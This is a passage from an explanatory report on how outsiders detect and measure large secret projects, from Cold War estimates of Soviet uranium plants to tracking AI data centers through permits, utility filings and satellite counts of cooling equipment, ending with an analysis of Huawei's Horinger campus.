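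Intelligence analysts also wanted to know how much bomb material the Soviet Union was producing, and one way to estimate this was to measure the electricity its uranium plants used. The main plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. The compressors need huge amounts of power, and a plant's output is proportional to the power it uses. The power figures were hard to get because the Soviet government classified information about electricity in the Urals and censored everything published about it.

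In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled Boston's power supply, found a photograph in *Ogonyok*, a popular Soviet magazine. It showed the control room for the Urals power grid in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), with a large wall diagram of the power stations, the transmission lines and the substations that supplied customers. A censor had taped over the names and meters. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Henry Lowenhaupt describes how he persuaded a skeptical Reeves to try to read the diagram.

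Reeves needed one station he could recognize, and he found it in the lower left corner, where a very long panel had the same pattern of outgoing lines that a Soviet trade journal showed for the Kama hydroelectric station. Other articles described the high-voltage lines from Kama to a substation near Sverdlovsk and on to a power station outside Chelyabinsk, so he could identify the panels at the other ends of those lines. He counted eight generators on the Chelyabinsk panel and five on another, which matched what a British delegation had seen at the two stations in 1957. He now knew how the diagram showed generators and roughly which way was north.

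The rest took about five months. Reeves used 103 Soviet newspaper and journal articles, reports from released prisoners of war, and photographs from camera balloons that had drifted over the Urals. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the region gave the length of one power line as 102 miles. The line officially ran to Sverdlovsk, but when Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad, he arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the gaseous diffusion plant. He also found a copy of the *Ogonyok* photograph, cropped slightly higher, that showed a substation there which the first copy had cut off.

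In April 1959 he estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and the pictures showed his estimate was only about 10% too high.

Reeves's work was impressive, but it relied on conditions that won't always hold. The CIA already knew or suspected where the plants were, so he only had to measure them. He also finished almost ten years after the first Soviet test, so his work showed the government how big the program was but came too late to warn it that the bomb was coming. And a diffusion plant makes only one product, so its power supply determines its output. A data center's power supply limits how much computing it can do but doesn't show what the computing is for.

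### Plants that need little power

Later nuclear programs were harder to measure this way because the technology changed. Gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it very fast, use around one-fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needs for the same work, and they fit in a much smaller building. Iran secretly built two centrifuge plants. The plant at Natanz had underground halls for about 50,000 machines, and the one at Fordow, in tunnels under a mountain near Qom, had room for about 3,000. Syria secretly built a reactor in the desert near the Euphrates to make plutonium. It generated no electricity for the grid, and the builders added extra walls and a false roof so that it would not look like a reactor from above.

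| Site | Work began | Public exposure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | about 2000–2001 | August 2002, by an Iranian opposition group | 1–2 years |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009, by the US, British and French governments | 2–3 years |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | September 2007, when Israel bombed it | 6 years |

The start date of Fordow's construction is uncertain. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, that work began in the second half of 2007. The IAEA answered that satellite images showed construction from 2006, and some earlier work between 2002 and 2004. If the earlier work counts, Iran kept the site secret from the public for up to seven years. Intelligence agencies knew sooner, and American officials said in 2009 that they had been watching Fordow for several years.

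Power use did not reveal any of these sites. The opposition group relied on people inside Iran, and for Syria the decisive evidence was photographs from inside the building, which Israel and the United States had by the spring of 2007. Satellite images then helped confirm what the sources had said. The Syrian case is the most worrying because the reactor was nearly finished before anyone stopped it. These examples also include only sites that somebody found, so they may make concealment look harder than it is.

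A small AI project would be more like Fordow, but a frontier project is currently much more like Verkh Neyvinsk. It needs hundreds of megawatts, and no known technique would cut that to a fiftieth, the way centrifuges did for uranium enrichment.

### How large a national AI project could be

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what such a program could build by the end of 2027 in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI. They assumed that the US government would start it, pool private companies' chips, and spend a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program at its peak. That share was 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, which would be about $122 billion a year now, and 0.8% for Apollo, or $244 billion.

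They estimated the number of chips from Nvidia's revenue. They projected it forward, took the American share, allowed for older chips losing value, and arrived at about 27 million H100-equivalents. That is 24 times as many as Colossus 2 has. With a run of 100 days at 40% utilization:

27,000,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8,640,000 s ≈ 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP

Berg and Ho get a higher figure, about 3 × 10^29, from the same number of chips and days. They get 1.2 × 10^29 when they instead calculate what $244 billion a year would buy over three years. Their overall estimate is 2 × 10^29, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and more than a hundred times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining. They also estimate that combining American companies' existing chips would give one project four or five times as much compute as the largest company has.

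The estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity looks too low. It appears to multiply the chips' power draw by their 40% utilization, but chips waiting for data still use a good deal of power. Without that factor, the figure would be 18.5 gigawatts. At Stargate Abilene's ratio of chips to power, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts of IT power, although the more efficient chips of 2027 would reduce that. The difference matters because the argument that one site could house the whole project relies on 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation planned for 2027 and on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first. The planned generation would cover 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. The United States generates about 500 gigawatts on average, so the project would take between 1.5% and nearly 4% of the country's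 electricity, a larger share than Oak Ridge took.

Berg and Ho do not predict that the project will happen or say how secret it would be. A smaller project could still be ahead of every company and would be easier to hide, but a government that wanted a large lead would have to take chips and power that others were using or expecting.

### Inputs, experts and cameras

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, is about how to protect such a project. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than a hundred people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers, data center executives and former special forces soldiers. They conclude that the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly" penetrated by Chinese intelligence. They want the government to prepare a new gigawatt data center with security designed in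 from the start, because they don't think it can be added later. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews and some of the text is redacted, so it is hard to judge how bad the problem is. But the supply chain weaknesses they describe don't depend on anonymous sources, and show how different the situation is from 1943.

In 1943 the government controlled the Manhattan Project's most important inputs. The uranium came largely from the Belgian Congo, and Groves tried to buy up the world's supply to keep it from anyone else. A wartime priority rating put the project ahead of other customers for almost everything else. An AI project would depend on chips designed by Nvidia and a few other companies and made in Taiwan. Harris and Harris add that many other data center components come from China, and that moving production to the United States would take years. The sellers are public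 companies, and Berg and Ho could make their estimate because Nvidia publishes its revenue. If the government took most of the chips, Nvidia's other customers would notice that their orders had not arrived.

The experts that a secret AGI project would need now work for private companies. Groves could bring many of the best physicists to a fenced site and restrict their travel during a war that most of them wanted to help win. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American companies are Chinese nationals, which they regard as a serious risk. Excluding these researchers would slow the project down, and a sudden wave of departures would make the news. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that the companies don't allow the government to talk to their staff. They also found Silicon Valley gossip "surprisingly reliable" as a guide to what is coming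 next. However, Flyorov's method of inferring a secret program from a lack of published papers would not work as well today, because AI companies already keep many of their methods to themselves.

The most important change since then may be that private companies now photograph most of the world's land from space and sell the pictures to anyone, so a government that censored its own newspapers would still have no control over what foreign researchers could see. During the Manhattan Project, Germany could not photograph Tennessee from the air. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls that he wanted to send a bomber over the Urals in December 1949 to photograph the Soviet plants, but the secretary of state refused permission. The United States had to wait for balloons and the U-2.

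A state would therefore have great trouble hiding the existence of a multi-gigawatt site. Hiding its purpose would be easier, because hundreds of other large data centers provide cover that the Manhattan Project lacked. A government could describe the site as a commercial cloud service, run real customers' work in one hall and train its own model in the next. Congress would be less of an obstacle if most of the money came from companies that were building the data centers anyway.

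An AGI project's progress and results might be easier to hide from outsiders than those of a bomb project. The Soviet test of 1949 put radioactive dust into the atmosphere, and American aircraft collected it over the Pacific. Finishing a training run releases nothing similar. Spies would probably be a bigger problem, though. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, but the country still needed four years, a supply of uranium and several hundred thousand workers to build one. Someone who copied a finished AI model would have the working product and could run it on chips that were already installed.

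## The public records a large data center leaves before it opens

An American company that wants a gigawatt of electricity has to deal with a utility, a county, a state environmental agency and usually a city water department. Most of these bodies publish at least part of what the company files. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is a good example because local reporters and state agencies documented nearly every step.

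### New Carlisle, from land to operation

St. Joseph County officials began talking to Amazon in the spring of 2023, Indiana Public Media (2024) reported, but the public heard only of a company called Razor5. That year Razor5 paid the owners of a 640-acre parcel $1 million for permission to survey it, according to WVPE's *Razor5 project could total $11 billion in investment, documents say* (2024). In November the county's redevelopment commission approved an agreement with Razor5 for 840 acres. A month later somebody mentioned Amazon at a county council meeting, Hometown News Now reported in *Mystery Project Near New Carlisle Already Underway*.

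Work started with a substation. Excavators were preparing the ground for it early in 2024, before Razor5 had committed to the main parcel. The county's development director, Bill Schalliol, said the company had to show the utility AEP that the ground would be ready when AEP could deliver electricity. If the company couldn't get the power, it would level the site and sell it. AEP's local subsidiary, Indiana Michigan Power, declined to discuss the substation, citing security.

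The county council received the tax papers on April 9, 2024. The papers listed $11 billion of investment, the parcels and 400 jobs, but still did not name the parent company. Amazon identified itself on April 25. That summer the county approved incentives that would save the company about $1.9 billion, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*.

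The electricity contract was harder to see. In July 2024 Indiana Michigan Power asked the state utility commission to approve new terms for customers with contracts above 150 megawatts. Inskeep, a witness in the case, had to put some of the utility's answers in a separate attachment marked "highly confidential". But the commission's files on a 15-year deal between Amazon and another Indiana utility, NIPSCO, described two gas plants of 1.3 gigawatts each and a large battery to serve the data centers, Utility Dive reported.

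In December 2024, South Bend's public works board considered a contract to take the site's wastewater. A memo from the City of South Bend (2024) described Amazon as a significant industrial user and listed cooling water in the discharge. The contract identifies the sites and cites a nondisclosure agreement between Amazon and the city.

The air permit gave outsiders their first detailed figures for power equipment. State officials discussed a draft at a local high school on December 5, 2024, and issued the permit on January 28, 2025. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Decision* (2025) gives the owner, the street address and the capacity of every backup generator. It classifies the business as data processing and does not mention AI or Anthropic. By then the first seven buildings had roofs or nearly did, judging by the timeline in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New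 Carlisle*. Epoch estimates that they began operating by June 2025, five months after the permit. That October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running there.

### What generators reveal about power

Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and diesel exhaust is why they need an air permit. If a company wants to keep the whole site running during a blackout, its generators have to cover the site's peak demand. The January 2025 permit lists 234 large generators:

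234 × 2,750 kW = 643.5 MW

Fourteen smaller units bring the total to 654 megawatts. Global Energy Monitor's *Project Rainier power station* lists a May 2025 permit for a second campus with the same capacity, which brings the combined total to 1,308 megawatts. Epoch's estimate of 1,037 megawatts of IT power implies about 1,244 megawatts of facility power, so the generators could supply all of it with about 5% to spare.

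This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI used the generator permits in its estimate. Epoch had few alternatives, since it normally estimates power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside.

Generator capacity is an upper bound on demand only if the company backs up the whole load. Epoch finds that some sites have much less backup than their peak demand, and that this is increasingly common among the largest AI data centers. Generator capacity can also overstate consumption. The Breathe Project puts generator capacity at all US data centers at 55 gigawatts and the centers' 2024 electricity use at about 200 terawatt-hours, an average of 23 gigawatts. Capacity was therefore more than twice average consumption, probably because companies install spares and halls take time to fill.

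An analyst may also miss a permit. Someone who had found only the first New Carlisle permit would have estimated the site at half its actual size. S&P Global reports that two permits cover 649 generators at another Amazon property. The utility Duke plans to run 57 of them as the main supply for less than a year, until a substation is ready, and the other 592 are for emergencies. Adding up all 649 would count some of the same demand twice.

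A permit describes what a company may build, which can differ from what it does build. WVPE (2026) reported that in June 2026 Indiana's regulators told Amazon it had installed two 1,600-kilowatt generators at New Carlisle with approval for 1,500-kilowatt ones, and had run equipment before filing the required affidavit of construction. The extra 200 kilowatts makes no difference to an estimate of a gigawatt site's power, but the late affidavit means that equipment was running before the official file recorded that it had been built.

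### How long outsiders know about a site

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing. In its notes on construction speed, it assumes by default that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if power or cooling equipment is missing. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that sites take 1 to 3.6 years to go from first construction to a gigawatt of facility power. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The range relied heavily on forecasts because Epoch AI expected the leading sites, including New Carlisle and Colossus 2, to reach a gigawatt in 2026.

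Epoch predicted that New Carlisle would get there in January 2026. Its later timeline implies March 23, about 25 months after land clearing began on February 9, 2024. Outsiders could know the following for these shares of the 25 months:

| What the public record contained | Available by | Share of construction time |
|---|---|---|
| A large project by an unnamed company on 840 acres | November 2023 | 100% |
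| An investment of $11 billion | April 9, 2024 | 92% |
| Amazon as the owner | April 25, 2024 | 90% |
| 654 MW of generators on the first campus | January 28, 2025 | 54% |
| 1,308 MW of generators on both campuses | May 1, 2025 | 42% |

The last two rows use the final permit dates, but the drafts were public somewhat earlier. New Carlisle had unusually good local coverage, so these shares may be higher than at a typical site.

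The local utility is usually the first to learn of a planned data center. Building the shell takes 18–24 months in most US markets, but the average wait for power is four years (Lovely 2026, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*). A company that depends on the grid therefore has to apply for power well before it clears any land.

Early records can still mislead readers about a data center's eventual purpose. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) notes that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to frontier AI only in early 2025. Nobody could have learned about an AI project from the site's original permits.

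### Shell companies and nondisclosure agreements

On April 23, 2024, Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, signed a nondisclosure agreement with Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary planning a data center in Richland Parish. Its terms make even its existence confidential and oblige each side to try to limit any disclosures the law requires, according to WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026). Moneywise reported that the data center was code-named Project Sucre. Meta now calls the site Hyperion.

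That autumn, the utility Entergy asked Louisiana's Public Service Commission to approve new gas plants for an unnamed customer. Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* reported that the filings ran to hundreds of redacted pages but gave the 1,400-acre location, an investment of at least $5 billion, a 1,500-megawatt plant next door and a 754-megawatt plant farther south. Residents had no official way to learn whose site it was until Meta announced the project in December, but anyone who read the filings could tell that it would need about two gigawatts.

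The exact load was still secret. The public version of the *Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel* leaves the number of megawatts blank. In February 2025 Entergy told the commission that Meta wanted more power, but redacted that number too, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn't Want Louisianans to Know*. Davante Lewis, the only one of five commissioners to vote against the plan, said in an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat that he still didn't know how much electricity the site would use. In July 2026 Meta announced that it would expand the site to 5 gigawatts of IT capacity, a figure that Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* repeats. The next month the commission overturned a judge's order that Meta hand over records behind its demand projections, according to Business Report's *Meta prevails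 as Louisiana regulators block disclosure of data center expansion records*.

Ownership can also change on paper. According to Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, Beignet Investor LLC now owns 80% of the data center and Meta owns 20%. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up Beignet. A search for property in Meta's name could miss the site, though reporters covered the financing.

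Such agreements have become common in Louisiana. Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) found at least 50 public officials who had signed one with the state's development agency since Landry took office, and none in the last four years of his predecessor. The agency's head, Susan Bourgeois, argues that companies need confidentiality because they are negotiating with several states and don't want competitors to know where they are looking. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project replies that by the time residents hear about a project, there is nothing left to negotiate. The agreements stop officials from talking, but someone trying to detect a large site can still look to public proceedings. A major facility in Louisiana needs an environmental permit with a public comment period, and the commission has to approve its power supply. The agreements also don't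 bind outside researchers. In August 2026 the research firm Cleanview identified Amazon as the developer of an 8,000-acre site in Pecos County, Texas, according to Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions* (2026).

### The turbines in Memphis

xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, tested what happens when a large site runs without the usual permits. It announced its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, on June 5, 2024, and soon began installing gas turbines to power it. Residents noticed them. On August 1 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, asked the county health department for the site's permits, and the department found none. The group tells the story in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. It represents opponents of the turbines in court, so its legal conclusions are one side's case.

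In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs that April showed 35, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running. Ordinary photographs can't easily show whether a turbine is running, but thermal images can, because a running turbine gives off hot exhaust. Aerial thermal images taken on April 24 showed more than 30 turbines in operation.

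County officials said the turbines were temporary and didn't need a permit. In July 2025 they approved 15 permanent ones, while thermal images from July 1 still showed 24 on the site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in January 2026 that even portable turbines require permits.

By then the dispute had moved to Mississippi, where an xAI affiliate had bought a former power plant in Southaven to supply Colossus 2. Epoch AI suggested in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the company may have chosen the site because approval would be faster there. Epoch inferred from the turbines, a battery facility and Musk's posts that 110,000 GB200 chips were operating at Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulators also considered the turbines portable and exempt. DroneXL (2026)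 reported that thermal images showed at least 15 still running nearly two weeks after the EPA's statement. The state approved 41 turbines in March 2026, and the civil rights organization NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act in April.

On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the suit and rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were "mobile sources". She has not decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). While trying to have the case paused, xAI told an appeals court that the US military relies on its Grok model for targeting.

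At Colossus 1, missing permits delayed a reliable count of the turbines by about ten months. The turbines were still visible, and the lack of permits gave opponents a reason to hire a plane.

### Where the record is thin

More sites now plan to generate their own electricity. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counts at least 74 planned gas plants that would connect directly to US data centers. A site with its own plant can open before it has a large grid connection, so the air permit is the main early record of its power supply.

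In Texas that record is easy to overlook. The Texas Tribune reports that regulators let Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, install ten gas turbines and 62 diesel generators under minor permits, which require no public notice or comment. Omaira Garcia, who lives next door, learned what the project was only after construction began in the summer of 2024. At least 38 Texas data centers have received minor permits for on-site power since 2024, according to a count by the newsroom Floodlight, also published by KEYT. The names on the documents may not help identify the developer. TCEQ's *Change of Name/Ownership* (2025), a form from the state's environmental agency, lists the new owner of the Abilene equipment as the "Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association", though the contact's Crusoe email address is a clue to who is behind it.

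Some US counties put few permits online, and practice varies even more between countries. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's installed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch looks mainly for large sites and has concentrated on the United States, so the rest is not necessarily secret.

China is the most important gap in the public records. Epoch studies Chinese sites and published a report on Huawei's Horinger data center in November 2026. But Chinese substations often sit inside ordinary-looking buildings, and where no planning documents are available, analysts have to rely on images and company statements. They can measure buildings that are standing or under construction, but they have much less evidence about sites where work has not begun.

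## How satellite images are turned into estimates of computing power

When permits are missing or out of date, outsiders can still estimate a large data center's power capacity from satellite images. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI counts this equipment in the images and calculates how much heat it can remove. From that, it estimates how much electricity the computers can use, and then how many chips there are. The images are good evidence of the power, but the estimate of the number of chips depends mostly on other information.

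### Finding and recognizing a site

A search usually starts with a written source, such as a company announcement, a news story or a post on social media. Epoch first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Its researchers knew some were in Madison County, so they looked at satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. Closer images showed buildings that matched the ones Amazon had built in Indiana. A search for one site sometimes turns up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

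Finding a data center without any lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch's database, warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to pick out if nobody knows where to look. The guide describes automatic detection as mostly an idea so far. An operator that kept a site's location out of every document and news report would therefore have some protection from public researchers, at least until someone found it by accident.

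Free images are enough for a first look at a site. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same places often, at ten meters per pixel, which is sharp enough to show when a company clears land and finishes a roof. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images at 30 centimeters per pixel or better, and a recent one can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

In these sharper images, Epoch looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

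- Cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, which are narrow boxes in a row beside the building. They have no visible fans, but may have exhaust stacks.
- A substation, where power from the grid arrives. In the United States it is usually a gray slab with electrical equipment and cables on top. In China, where substations are often indoors, only the cables may be visible.

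A single feature, such as cooling equipment or a building's size, is weak evidence of an AI data center. Researchers in Germany and Switzerland used an AI model to find cooling units in aerial photographs of Manhattan, count their fans and calculate their capacity. They estimated a total of about 10.6 gigawatts, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Using AI to Measure Cooling Demand from Aerial Imagery*, with the highest values in Midtown and the Financial District. That is far more cooling than any AI data center has, but it serves a city full of offices. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

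### From fans to megawatts

The analyst next has to identify the cooling equipment in the image. Air-cooled chillers work like very large air conditioners and have many small fans, such as the 24 on each chiller at Stargate Abilene in Texas. Cooling towers evaporate water and have a few fans, each several meters across. Dry coolers blow air over closed pipes without evaporating water, and their fans can also be large.

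To connect what is visible with how much heat a unit removes, Epoch collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted regressions to them. A regression is a statistical formula that predicts one quantity from others. For an air-cooled chiller, Epoch's formula predicts cooling capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers have a different formula, and the models also draw on the diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit. The rest is arithmetic:

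IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is slightly above one because the cooling equipment removes heat from power supplies and lights as well as from the IT equipment, so the cooling capacity is between the site's IT power and its facility power.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of the first part. One of its buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this Epoch's model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document gives the towers' capacity in a different form, as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute make one cooling-tower ton, and one ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

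144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 tons × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this confirms only the step from fans to cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists just 79 megawatts of IT power for each building. Dividing the calculated cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts by a typical overhead would give more than twice that. Spare towers could account for some of the difference. The standard conversion also assumes that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit in the tower, and if it cools by only half as much, the same flow removes half as much heat.

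Mistaking the type of equipment can cause a larger error. When Epoch first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the large fans beside the building for cooling towers, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch realized that this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the same size of fan because they evaporate no water. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building's IT power at 369 megawatts, about a quarter of the first estimate, based on company statements, regulatory filings and chip data rather than the cooling model. An error of 50% would have looked reasonable, and Epoch would have needed a second source to find it.

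### How far off the power estimates are

Manufacturers' data suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on the conditions in which the unit runs. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. It has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and describes its estimates for both as near-perfect. For other sites, it compared the model's results with another estimate, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of those estimates.

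That range probably makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is. The largest errors were higher before Epoch adjusted the model, partly to fit the same reference data, and some of the reference values are also estimates. The factor of 1.4 mentioned earlier is a safer guide. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within that factor of the true value, so a site listed at 500 megawatts has an 80% chance of being between about 360 and 700 megawatts.

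Colossus 2 in Memphis provides a further check, because its owner disclosed its power in an S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. In an image from September 8, 2025, Epoch counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 megawatts. The S-1 describes the first group of machines as about 110,000 GB200 chips with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as the power of the servers alone, and adds switches and other equipment to get 239 megawatts of IT power. The chillers would have covered 84% of that. By June 2026 the site had grown to an estimated 946 megawatts, while the estimate from the cooling equipment was about 850, or 90% of the total. Both cooling estimates were therefore too low, but by less than the factor of 1.4. The 946 megawatts comes mainly from the company's numbers, and the images helped to confirm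 that the company had finished its planned expansion.

At Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of each building's facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and Epoch calculated the others from the cooling equipment and the chips. It chose 147 megawatts, which it judged the most trustworthy and consistent figure, rather than the midpoint of about 165.

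Later evidence supports the choice. The site's two substations have capacities of 200 megawatts and 1 gigawatt, which comes to 150 megawatts for each of the eight buildings. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, said it had delivered six of the buildings, with 618 megawatts between them. That is 103 megawatts each:

147 MW of facility power ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power

The agreement is very close, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that the developer, Crusoe, had already reported the same 103 megawatts per building. Oracle's announcement is therefore weaker evidence that satellite images alone can measure a building this precisely, and stronger evidence that the companies built what they had planned.

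It is also hard to tell from an image when a building starts operating. In March 2026, Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. A month later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operating, which matched two buildings rather than four. Epoch dated the start of the other two to late May. Counting them as soon as they looked complete would have doubled the estimate of the site's compute two months too early. Epoch now lists a million H100-equivalents for Abilene, a quarter of them in the seventh and eighth buildings. Oracle gave no start date for those two, but Epoch includes them because earlier buildings took about seven months to go from the same stage to operation.

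### From megawatts to chips

Companies sometimes state how many chips they have installed and of what type. Epoch trusts these statements more than cooling for estimating power, but they are less common. Usually the number of chips is instead calculated from IT power, as in the earlier example of a gigawatt site. At Abilene, dividing 103 megawatts per building by 2.09 kilowatts per GB200 chip gives about 49,000 chips, close to the 50,000 that Epoch assumes for the first building.

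Epoch infers which chips a building uses from a separate database of which companies own which chips, not from the images. It normally assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. It assumes that a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200, and that a Google building that opened in early 2026 uses a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. This reasoning could be circular, because part of the ownership data comes from Epoch's earlier work on the same data centers, but Epoch says it uses only the independent part.

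The three Omaha buildings now operating show how much depends on this assumption. Epoch lists the same IT power for all of them, but the compute differs:

| Omaha building | Began operating | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| Second | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
| Third | June 2026 | 79 | 111,000 |

Epoch estimates that the third building has nearly three times the compute of the first, because it opened two years later, when Google had better chips. If Google has since replaced the chips in the first building, the estimate for that building is far too low. Satellite images would not show the change if the cooling towers stayed the same.

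### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The method is most useful in a country with few public records. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) applied it to a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones of three-story buildings that look nearly identical, but the buildings in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers can pack more than ten times as much power into the same space as the industry average, so they need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the north zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

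That left four apparently complete buildings. From the cooling units on them, the model estimated up to 286 megawatts of IT power.

The researchers then worked out how many of the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like condensed water vapor above at least one cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts" around them. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan appears in a slightly different position in each color. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one building that the researchers did not count at first. In March 2026 it had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and there was no vapor. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked in front, so the researchers counted it. Three of the four buildings were operating by August. According to a local government announcement in September, the builders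 had completed the acceptance paperwork for the fourth, which Epoch expects to open in December.

Moving fans prove that a building is producing heat, but they do not show how full it is. Epoch therefore reduced the estimates to about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger development area. For all four buildings this gives:

286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

The three that are running account for 170 megawatts of that. The remaining steps concern the chips:

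| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment on four buildings | Up to 286 MW | Images and the cooling model |
| Buildings in operation | Three of four | Images |
| Racks in use | About 76% | A reported average for the area |
| Type of chip | Almost all Ascend 910C | Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month delay |
| Number of chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Calculated from the rows above |
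| Speed of an Ascend 910C | 0.76 of an H100 | Huawei's disclosures |

The resulting estimate for Horinger is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's total of about 1.1 million, and even the top of the interval would be 13%.

Horinger's 170 megawatts are 18% of Colossus 2's IT power, but its estimated share of computing power is smaller because Huawei's chips do much less computation per watt than Nvidia's. If the same buildings held Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, at the rate of 1.2 million per gigawatt calculated earlier. That is well above the top of the confidence interval. The images would look much the same with either company's chips, but Cottier and Bye have good reasons to assume Huawei's. Huawei owns the site, and its documents indicate that the campus has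 the company's own servers for training and running large models.

Cottier and Bye also checked whether Huawei could have supplied so many chips. They estimate that it had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have needed about 11% of them, which is plausible for a flagship site. After a broad search of China's main data center regions, they think only two of the other sites they reviewed are likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. If they are right, no single Chinese site yet comes close to the American leaders in compute, though they can't rule out larger sites that they didn't examine.

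### Checking what companies announce

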